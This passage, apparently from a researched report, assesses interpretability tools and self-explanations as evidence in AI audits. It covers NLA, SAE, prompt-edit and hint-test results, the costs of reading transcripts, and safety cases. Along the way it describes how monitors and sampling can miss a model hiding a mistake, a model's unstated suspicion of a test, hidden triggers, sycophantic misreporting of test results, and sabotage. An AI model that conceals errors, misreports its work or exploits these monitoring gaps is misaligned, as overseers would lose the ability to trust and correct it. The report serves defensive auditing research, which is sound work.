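The predictor did use its tools, which changed its yes/no answer on 8–16% of the claims, sometimes for the better. In one example, a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot write text. The claim was that Gemma would change its advice if the user added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was distinguishing between models that write text and models that don't. The predictor lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

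In another example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that the setting didn't matter. Its estimate of the probability that the setting caused the behaviour fell from 0.56 to 0.32, even though the setting was the cause.

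The NLA made the predictor more likely to answer that the edit would have no effect, both in these two examples and across the whole test. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims. Some of the apparent successes may therefore come from this general tendency rather than from anything the descriptions revealed about the case.

The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. For 479 true claims, a judge model checked every NLA description that the predictor had requested. It found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three, or 0.6%. Checking the descriptions of every token in the conversations raised this to only 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already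 see in the conversation. Adding them to the predictor's estimates improved the score by just 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. If a model has a secret word and a tool keeps returning "tree" in conversations that never mention trees, the auditor has an obvious clue. But the words "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so any tool that reads the activations should find them. The auditor needs to know which parts of the prompt affected the answer, and a list of what the activations contain does not show this.

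### How far the negative result reaches

The test covers only one of the ways auditors might use these tools. Every claim is about an edit to the prompt, so the cause is always somewhere in the text the predictor has already read. But the causes that interest auditors most may not be in the text. The Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6 came from faulty training examples, and a model's unspoken suspicion of a test may not correspond to any particular words in the prompt. A tool that reveals hidden content could add more in such cases.

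Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is a stand-in for these harder cases. But if a tool cannot help where researchers can check the answer, they see less reason to rely on it where nobody can. This is a good argument against taking an NLA's causal claims on trust. It is a weaker argument against using an NLA to find out whether a model is representing a test or a grader, because the experiment did not measure that.

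The predictor could also only read the activations, not change them. This restriction was necessary because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and steering or activation patching would come close to doing the same. But real auditors can intervene to test a hypothesis that a description suggests, whereas the predictor was given the hypothesis and could not test it.

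All three tools describe activations, which may be the wrong place to look for a causal link. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that auditors may need access to the model's weights or circuits. Attribution graphs would be an obvious tool to try. Or the activations may contain the link and the current tools may miss it, in which case better training could help. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. No one knows the best achievable score either, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

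The test also used more modest models and tools than Anthropic's audits did. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B are fairly small open models, and the researchers used publicly available NLAs for them. Anthropic's NLAs for its frontier models may be more informative, but the comparison did not include them.

Anyone who can run the model could settle every claim in the test by making the edit and counting the replies. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their evaluation. A full investigation with CHIVE cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model, so when a behaviour is frequent and its cause may lie in the prompt, editing the prompt is a better first step for auditors than reading activations.

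### What a fair test would need

A fairer test would start from behaviour that arose in ordinary training and has a cause outside the prompt. Developers are in the best position to supply such cases. When they suspect that certain training examples caused a behaviour, they can retrain the model without those examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. They could then give the original model to auditors who do not know the result.

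Researchers should allow auditors with and without tools the same number of experiments. For example, each auditor could rerun the model 20 times, including any steering or patching runs. The researchers would then compare how often each group found the cause and how many runs it took. This would allow tools that intervene on the model, and it would also give credit to tools whose descriptions only point the auditor towards the right experiment. Some of the models should lack the kind of fault the auditors are looking for, so that false alarms count against a tool.

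Rare behaviour needs a separate approach, because CHIVE considers only what happens in at least 30% of replies. If a model deceives its user in 1% of replies, a batch of 30 has only a 26% chance of containing at least one example (1 − 0.99³⁰). Measuring whether an edit to the prompt changes such a rate takes thousands of replies. Auditors often care about behaviour this rare, and because prompt experiments need so many replies to study it, a tool that reads activations would have more room to improve on them.

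Natural cases with a known cause will probably remain scarce, so researchers will keep using planted behaviours too. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each behaviour in several ways, including distilled models among the versions, and matching and reporting how often each version shows the behaviour. Distilling a model from a teacher trained on pairs of answers takes far fewer resources than repeating a stage of the original training, and in their experiments the resulting models were about as hard to interpret.

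## Can a model's account of its own reasons serve as audit evidence?

An auditor who wants to know why a model did something can also read the model's own account, either in its chain of thought or in a self-explanation given when someone asks afterwards. The chain of thought is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so it can influence that answer. A self-explanation comes after the answer and can't have influenced it. If the invented coding assistant says it reported 40 passes because the log was long, that sentence is just a continuation of the text.

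Even a chain of thought may leave out the real reasons for a model's answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or removed steps from it to test whether the model needed it. The paper's own method inserts errors and checks whether the rest of the text follows them. Such tests can show that the reasoning influences the answer, but they can't show that it mentions every other influence.

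### The hint test

To look for missing reasons, researchers mostly use a hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that favours one of the answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". If the model switches to the suggested answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

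acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the cue's influence ÷ all switches

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues made it widely known that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. When a cue suggested an answer, models interpreted the evidence selectively to justify it and did not mention the cue. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that models from that period acknowledged such cues at rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

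Young then tested 12 newer open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The rates at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, sycophancy hints, which appeal to the user's opinion, had one of the lowest rates, at 53.9%. Auditors should care about this kind in particular, because users often state their opinions but rarely paste in a leaked answer key.

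The total of 41,832 runs matches the number expected if each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. If that is how the runs were done, some answers probably changed by chance, and leaving the hint out of the explanation was correct in those cases.

A model could also get a perfect acknowledgement rate by blaming the hint every time. Hase and Potts prevent this with a score that combines two rates:

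G = √(R × S)

A second language model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. R is the share of influenced answers that the monitor identifies correctly, S is the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies correctly, and G is the geometric mean of R and S. If R is 0.5 and S is 0.9, G is 0.67. A model that always attributes its answers to the hint has an R of 1 and an S of 0, so its G is 0.

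Other weaknesses are harder to repair. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hints change the answers of better models less often, which leaves fewer changed answers to study. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. The paper also cites studies in which asking for an explanation made the model's answers worse. An auditor who asks for reasons may therefore get an explanation of behaviour that differs slightly from what the model does when it isn't asked.

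### Missing reasons on ordinary prompts

Models also leave out reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this on standard benchmarks in models with and without long reasoning, though it was generally less common in those with long reasoning. For example, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Its reasoning supports each answer but omits that the order of X and Y made a difference.

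Karvonen and colleagues found more varied cases by running CHIVE, their method of editing prompts to find causes, on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. In one case, a user asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

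In another case, the model's reasoning left out the important decision but gave no false reason. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 replies, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote about a peace-seeking leader in only 3 replies. Its knowledge of the real Wilson apparently overrode the request.

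Karvonen and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not measure how common such cases are. Their results also suggest that reasoning helps a reader predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. A predictor that saw only the conversation scored 0.87 on this task when the conversation included reasoning and 0.81 in the test without it. The two tests covered different behaviours, so the comparison is rough.

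Written reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If the coding assistant writes "three tests failed, but the user wants good news", the auditor has a strong lead and can test it by changing what the user seems to want. If the reasoning contains no such sentence, the assistant may still have misreported the results to please the user. Auditors may get fewer of these leads in future. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as reporting in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

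### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence for self-explanations comes from a test that does not look for omissions. Mayne and colleagues asked whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then sees another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and predicts the first model's answer, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

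gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from real datasets. Explanations from every model helped, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. A gain of 100% was impossible because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%.

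However, 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men. Of the seven datasets, the explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, the subject closest to what a safety auditor would ask about. The average gain there was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes.

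Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on the unexpected behaviours found by CHIVE, but explanations from untrained models did not help readers. They suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. In the earlier study, the model made a yes/no decision from a short list of facts, so an explanation only had to indicate which facts mattered. The causes in open-ended prompts are more varied, and a model may have no way to report that it was copying a default setting or favouring the first item on a list.

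Mayne and colleagues note that their measure is an average, which may not give enough assurance where a single failure is serious. The models they studied also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and it is unknown whether the results would hold for a model with such an incentive.

### Training a model to acknowledge hints

If models do not mention their reasons by default, developers could train them to do so. Hase and Potts based their training on the same idea of prediction. A model answers a question that contains a hint, and a second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to say that the hint influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to write a version that leads to the right prediction. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful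 reasoning less likely.

In one example, a woman asked whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable, and said she thought it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, and its reasoning included no discussion of the effect of her opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then agreed with her. The training was meant only to make the model's sycophancy visible, not to reduce it.

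The method improved the monitor's score by 35 points on hints but by only about 2 points on general questions, where a language model wrote related questions instead of adding or removing a hint. On two of the four datasets, this small gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and saw no transfer between the settings.

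The training also had little effect on hints against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, G rose from 53% to 57% on these hints, but from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer. An auditor who sees a high score on a hint test should therefore ask which hints it covered and whether the developer trained the model on similar ones.

Outside auditors usually cannot train the model, but they can change the prompt. When Hase and Potts described the prediction test in Qwen3-235B's prompt, the model's reasoning revealed the effect of hints more often. Training still did 25 points better than the best of these prompts.

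### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used a wider range of training examples. After a model had replied to a prompt, they asked it whether a certain edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. For example, they asked whether renaming "max" and "min" in the function randomNum(max, min) would change the model's description of the range. The model had to answer yes or no, and the correct answer came from the CHIVE experiments. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

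After the training, both models improved on new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts, and on hint tests, which were not in the training data. Earlier training on hints had not generalised as broadly.

The improvement on the hint tests was also uneven. When the hint was the user's opinion, Qwen3-8B predicted before training that removing it would change the answer in every case. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. On exam questions with other hints, the figures after training were 83% and 53%, so it still often predicted a change when there was none. The larger model instead missed most of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer, identifying only 11% of them even after training.

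On the new investigations, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the same conversation. An auditor who can use a strong outside model may therefore gain little from training the audited model to predict itself.

A developer who wants to do this anyway has to avoid changing the behaviour the model is supposed to explain. In a preliminary experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model on ordinary conversations. This kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

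### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider can learn?

A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has information about its internal state that no outsider has, which researchers call privileged access. To test for this, they train the model and a second model on the same data about the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access and uses it, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

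*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the new answer would be. Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size, using their own wider set of edits. They trained both models to predict Qwen's answers and both to predict Llama's, with 23,944 training examples each time. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

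| Study | Task | Model explaining itself | Another model explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Predict the effect of removing a hint | 83.4% exactly right | 58.1% exactly right |
| Li and colleagues | Predict the effect of activation patching | 64.0% exactly right | 54.1% exactly right |
| Mayne and colleagues | Help a reader predict answers, without special training | Gain of 30.2–35.9% | Gain of 28.0–33.2% |
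| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict the effect of varied prompt edits | No better than the other model | As good as the model itself |

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues, using other models, also found no advantage with hints. Or a model may have to learn how it usually behaves before it can use any inside information. That learning takes little data with hints, but with varied edits both models may still have been learning the general patterns.

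Another possibility is that a model asked about a hint partly works through the original question again without using the hint. This would give it an advantage over a model with different knowledge, even if it had no insight into how the hint had affected it. This would count as privileged access, but an auditor could get the same information by deleting the hint and running the model again.

The negative result is also useful for audits. If a second model can learn to predict the first one equally well, auditors do not have to rely on the first model's answers about itself. A deceptive model could give false answers, but it would have less influence over a separate predictor trained on its measured behaviour.

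### Why trained explanations misled strong readers

Yes/no predictions help only if the auditor has already thought of the right edit. A free-form explanation could suggest a cause that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained their models to write out CHIVE's full findings, including the causes, the experiments that supported them and the explanations that the experiments had ruled out.

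On the hint tests, the larger model's explanations were correct about whether the hint was responsible for its answer in 68% of cases after training, up from 59% before. The smaller model's explanations did not improve. Opus 4.8 was correct in 64% of cases when it explained the larger model's answers as an outside observer.

Karvonen and colleagues gave explanations from new investigations to five reader models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and had the readers predict the effects of edits. The trained model's explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The explanations confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong. The reports in the training data contained measured results, but the trained model ran no experiments, so the results in its own reports were guesses. An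 NLA's verbalizer may learn to invent details in a similar way.

The test may understate what the models learned. Strong readers already predicted well from the conversation alone, so an explanation had to be very good to help them. Many conversations also had several plausible causes, and a correct explanation of one might not help with a question about another. But an auditor is probably a strong reader too, and would have the same trouble telling a real finding from an invented one.

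Li and colleagues are more optimistic about training models to explain themselves, but they also write that people must check these explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. The explanations are easier to check because they are worded specifically. If, according to an explanation, renaming a variable removes an error, the auditor can rename it and count the errors in 30 new replies.

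## How much of a large model can be explained at a bearable cost?

An auditor who already has a specific explanation can test it with little effort by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new replies. Looking for explanations throughout a model takes far more effort, because someone has to build a tool for that model, run it on the transcripts and read what it produces. A probe takes little effort to build, run and read, but an auditor can use it to answer only one question. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a lot of resources to build for a whole model, but few to run. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take a lot of resources to build and to run, and they produce far more text than anyone can read.

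### Building a tool for each model

Training a single SAE takes a modest amount of compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports a training time of about 12 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for an SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Training takes longer for larger models, because the model has to process all that text to supply the activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that training a batch of 30 SAEs on two chips took about 17 hours for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and about 60 hours for one with 9 billion.

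The computing power and storage needed grow quickly when a developer wants to cover every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of tools for five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. The team trained SAEs at three places in each layer, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. For the model with 4 billion weights and 34 layers, that makes 34 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 408 SAEs, not counting the extra ones at selected layers or the versions for the chat model. Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters in total. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power as it took to train Gemma 2 9B. A developer can supply these resources once per model family, but few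 outside auditors could.

Tools that connect the layers are even harder to scale. A cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE, imitates the computations of many layers together. Its decoder links every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights. McDougall and colleagues found that these transcoders gave simpler attribution graphs than separate tools for each layer, but they trained them only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. The simpler graphs are therefore not available for the much larger models that worry auditors most.

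Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for an NLA on one layer of Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours, excluding the warm start. That is about 50 times the figure for the single SAE above, though the comparison is rough because the two tools were for different models. They warn that the whole procedure may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

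Developers can reuse some of this work. An NLA trained on one version of a model seems to work on other fine-tuned versions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. A forum post, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, tests reuse across different models. It converts SAE feature directions from a Qwen model into the activation space of a Gemma model, then uses a verbalizer trained for Gemma to describe them. The descriptions reliably followed the features' meaning. If this also works for whole activations in large models, a few good verbalizers could serve many models, but the conversion might lose concepts that the second model lacks or represents differently.

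### Running the tool and reading its output

Probes and SAEs produce numbers that a program can filter, so a developer might be able to run them on every token of a large training run. An NLA can't keep up, because it writes up to about 500 tokens about each activation. Suppose an auditor wants to examine a long coding session of 100,000 tokens:

100,000 activations × 500 tokens = 50 million tokens

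Describing every token of a 100,000-token session at just one layer would produce about 50 million tokens of text. At 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token, a person would need about 2,500 hours to read the descriptions, more than a working year, compared with about five hours for the session itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Neuronpedia's public service allows each user 120 requests an hour by default, each covering up to 16 tokens, so processing the session would take about 52 hours.

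Having a strong language model read the transcript is a cheap alternative to these descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate when a book was written, how old a blogger was and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. When the answer is in the text, using a stronger model to read it may therefore be cheaper than using an NLA, but this doesn't help with information that the text lacks.

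Attribution graphs produce much less output, but people need longer to interpret it. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. They also estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours. At three hours per attempt and one success in four, each useful graph takes an expert 12 hours. An auditor can do this for a few puzzling incidents, such as the tool result of 492, but not for thousands of transcripts.

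### What a random sample misses

To cut the cost, an auditor can read only some of the tokens, such as the 50 random ones per transcript in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure of unstated suspicion. If a share p of the tokens carries a signal, the chance that a sample of n tokens includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of tokens with the signal | Chance that 50 tokens include one | Tokens needed for a 95% chance | Text to read, at 500 tokens each |
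|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 | 14,500 tokens |
| 1% | 39% | 299 | about 150,000 tokens |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million tokens |

In the 100,000-token session, 0.1% is 100 tokens, which is long enough for a model to decide to hide a mistake and carry on working. The sample would miss this 19 times out of 20. The table also assumes the NLA mentions the signal whenever it reads a token that carries it. If it does so only half the time, the 39% falls to 22%.

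Spacing the sampled tokens evenly helps a little when the signal forms one continuous block. If the auditor reads 50 of 100,000 tokens, or one in every 2,000, even spacing gives a 50% chance of detecting a block of 1,000 tokens, compared with 39% for random sampling.

Sampling probably explains part of the undercount of stated suspicion in the blackmail scenario. If the model states its suspicion in one 30-token sentence of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses that sentence about 61% of the time. A larger sample might not have found much more, though, because the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test either.

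The researchers could notice this undercount because the suspicion was also in the text, where an ordinary search would find it. Auditors could regularly check their sampling against counts of stated suspicions, but they have no such count for suspicions that a model never states.

An auditor who knows where a model tends to hold the relevant information can read fewer tokens. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests with secret words, the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Anthropic read the same position when it looked for suspicion in Mythos Preview. Generating one description per turn takes little compute, but it may miss something that the model first represents halfway through a long answer. The auditor could also run a probe or an SAE, which takes less compute, on every token and use the NLA only on the tokens it flags. The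 NLA would then help explain those tokens, but the auditor would still miss anything the probe or SAE failed to flag.

### Averaging neighbouring activations

An auditor can average the activations of neighbouring tokens, instead of skipping tokens, and have the NLA describe each average. With windows of 64 tokens, the long session needs about 1,560 descriptions, which total less than 800,000 tokens of text.

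How well averaging activations over tokens works depends on how long the signal lasts. Suppose each activation contains unrelated content of strength σ that varies independently from token to token. Averaging w tokens reduces this content to σ ÷ √w. A signal of strength s that is present in all w tokens keeps its full strength, so it becomes √w times clearer against the background. If the signal is present in only one token, averaging reduces it to s ÷ w, and it becomes √w times less clear. With 16 tokens, a lasting signal is four times as clear and a brief one a quarter as clear. Neighbouring activations actually have much in common, so the gain for lasting signals will usually be smaller and the loss for brief ones larger.

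Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects in Qwen3-8B. The secret words, which appeared mainly at one position, became harder to recover with every increase in window size. For a longer-lasting signal, they gave the model clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, but broke a tool it needed. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions revealed the invention with phrases like "mock license records". These descriptions became more common as the window grew, then less common once the window was longer than the invented passage.

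This result is encouraging for audits of long transcripts, but the researchers knew where the invented answer was and centred the window on it. An auditor would have to divide the transcript into windows without knowing this, and some windows would contain only the edge of an invented passage. The scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare different types of NLA.

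One NLA was also trained on averages, with a quarter of its training examples using an average over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens as input. It recovered secret words and injected concepts from wide windows better than a similar NLA without this training, and did about as well on most single-token tests. An auditor could use such a tool to scan a transcript in wide windows and then read individual tokens in the suspicious ones. This would reduce the reading considerably, but the first scan could still miss a brief signal because averaging dilutes it.

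### What a complete reading would still miss

Even a description of every token would leave out part of what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance in activations, so the reconstructions miss 20–40%. An auditor can't assume the missing part is unimportant, because the subject and style of a text may account for most of the variance, while a decision to conceal an error might change the activation only slightly.

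McDougall and colleagues also note that SAEs completely miss some features that larger dictionaries capture, and they list the practical importance of this as an open question. Their largest dictionaries, with about a million features, cover one place in each of four layers per model, so an auditor has to use smaller ones elsewhere. Building larger dictionaries everywhere would take more compute, and nobody knows what size would be enough.

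The choice of layer can also leave gaps in what explanations cover, and it mattered in the search for Haiku 3.5's hidden objective. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but when they injected concepts at layer 12, it described them more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than from those at layer 24.

Reading every layer of a 60-layer model would increase the 50 million tokens of description to 3 billion. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026) identifies this kind of layer-by-layer search as a weakness of existing tools. It proposes that a program first locate the important signals and then combine them into one representation, but this is only a research plan.

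Bazzani and Mossing's extended NLA produces one description for 28 layers, which leaves less to read. But it is trained only to rebuild layer 24, so it may omit information from other layers that doesn't help with that task. The researchers also trained it to rebuild five layers instead and saw no clear benefit.

The model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it cannot describe, although other tools can detect the trigger in its activations. They are unsure whether an NLA would reveal such safety-relevant information. Explaining more tokens or layers would not solve this problem, so an auditor worried about hidden triggers also needs a different type of tool.

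### Having language models do the reading

People cannot read output on this scale, so language models do most of the reading and labeling. The larger of the two standard dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 has 256,000 features. Dictionaries of this size at three places in each of the 4-billion-weight model's 34 layers give about 26 million features to label. A person labeling one feature per minute would need more than 200 working years.

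Barez and colleagues describe how one language model can label a feature and a second can test the label by using it to predict how active the feature will be on new text. McDougall and colleagues also used a language model, rather than people, to score the features in Gemma Scope 2.

Automation makes labelling affordable, but a model that mislabels one type of feature can repeat the mistake millions of times. Barez and colleagues also warn that people may trust the results because they look thorough. If developers use automated explanations to improve the models that write later explanations, errors could compound. The survey rates automated interpretability low on robustness to deception.

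It proposes several safeguards:

- Experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged.
- The pipeline repeats its explanations with different settings or models, and inconsistent answers trigger a review.
- It tests some explanations causally, for instance with activation patching.
- Auditors build features designed to fool the pipeline, and also test it on features whose meaning they already know.
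- Regulators treat unchecked explanations as weak evidence and repeat the analysis when developers fine-tune the model.

These are sensible checks, but a fixed percentage does not suit the largest tools. Reviewing 5% of 26 million labels at one minute each would take more than ten working years. A random sample of 400 labels would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 5 percentage points. But it would probably miss the few features related to concealment, so experts also need to review labels that sound relevant to safety, as Barez and colleagues suggest. Neither review is likely to find a concealment feature that the model has labelled "legal documents". Tests on features with known meanings can estimate how often such mistakes happen, if those features resemble the natural ones.

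Describing every token would also produce many false alarms. In Bazzani and Mossing's test of invented answers, about 1% of the descriptions from honest transcripts triggered one. At that rate, the 100,000-token session would produce about 1,000. If another 100 tokens belonged to an invented answer and the judge flagged all of them, only one alarm in eleven would be correct. Someone would have to read or test all 1,100 flagged descriptions, which could contain more than half a million tokens.

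Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two graders each miss 10% of the worrying descriptions and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same descriptions, the second grader adds nothing. Anthropic's audits are vulnerable to this problem because Claude models both write the descriptions and grade much of the output. A grader from another company would probably share fewer of these mistakes, but still some.

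Barez wants human experts to provide the outside check. In his example, a doctor sees that a model based its diagnosis on an assumption about the patient's age group, and recognises that it is wrong for this patient. This works because the doctor knows about the patient independently of the model, but nobody has comparable knowledge of whether a model has classified its input as a likely test.

For claims of that kind, auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on another model's interpretation. They can edit a prompt and count how often a clearly defined result occurs, compare a report with a tool's log, or look for the faulty training examples that an explanation predicts. Automation can produce thousands of explanations at little extra cost, but each check needs its own experiment or search. The number of explanations an auditor can rely on therefore depends more on the budget for testing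 them than on how many activations a tool can describe.

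## Does an audit that finds nothing show that a model is safe?

One bad transcript can prove that the invented coding assistant misreports test results, but an auditor can rule the problem out only by generalizing from clean transcripts to untested cases. Statistics can partly justify this generalization. If the assistant misreported results on 0.1% of its tasks, 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would all be clean only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so an auditor who finds no misreporting in such a sample can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

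However, a popular assistant might do a million tasks a day, and misreporting 0.1% of them would mean 1,000 misreports a day. The bound also covers only tasks from the same pool as the sample. If the assistant misreports only very long logs, or only when a task doesn't look like a test, the pool may contain no misreports. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the search itself, especially how often it would have found the behaviour if the model had it.

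### Safety cases

A developer that wants to release a model despite this uncertainty can write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

For the coding assistant, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for programmers who review its code before using it. Two supporting claims could be that the assistant rarely misreports test results, and that reviewers would notice most of the remaining misreports. Test runs directly support the first supporting claim. An explanation could extend that support to untested logs if it showed that the old misreports came from a reward for cheerful reports and that retraining removed this mechanism.

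A false explanation does more harm as a premise in a safety case than as a lead for further investigation, because it leaves the argument unsupported while every test still appears to pass.

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of such arguments for future models with more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a forum summary, they rest on interpretability, AI control (safeguards that should hold even if the model works against them) and the incentives that training creates. Roger Grosse, who wrote the sketches, warned that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

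In the interpretability sketch, the developer identifies "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitors them after release. If these features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find these features. Automatic labelling needs examples of text that activates a feature, and these features should almost never activate in a model fit for release. The developer might use stories about harmful plans as examples, but could then end up monitoring a feature for fiction instead. The monitor would raise no alarm, and the developer would take that as evidence that the model is safe.

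Anthropic later wrote a roughly complete safety case for Claude Opus 4 as a pilot, and knew of no such document from another frontier developer. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports that it took six months, required information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages, covering nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. He considers the traditional division of safety cases into capability, alignment and control inadequate for today's models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if unmonitored. It is hard to argue that such models are too weak to do harm, so the case has to rely more on what they tend to do and on the safeguards around them.

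### What a clean audit does to a 10% suspicion

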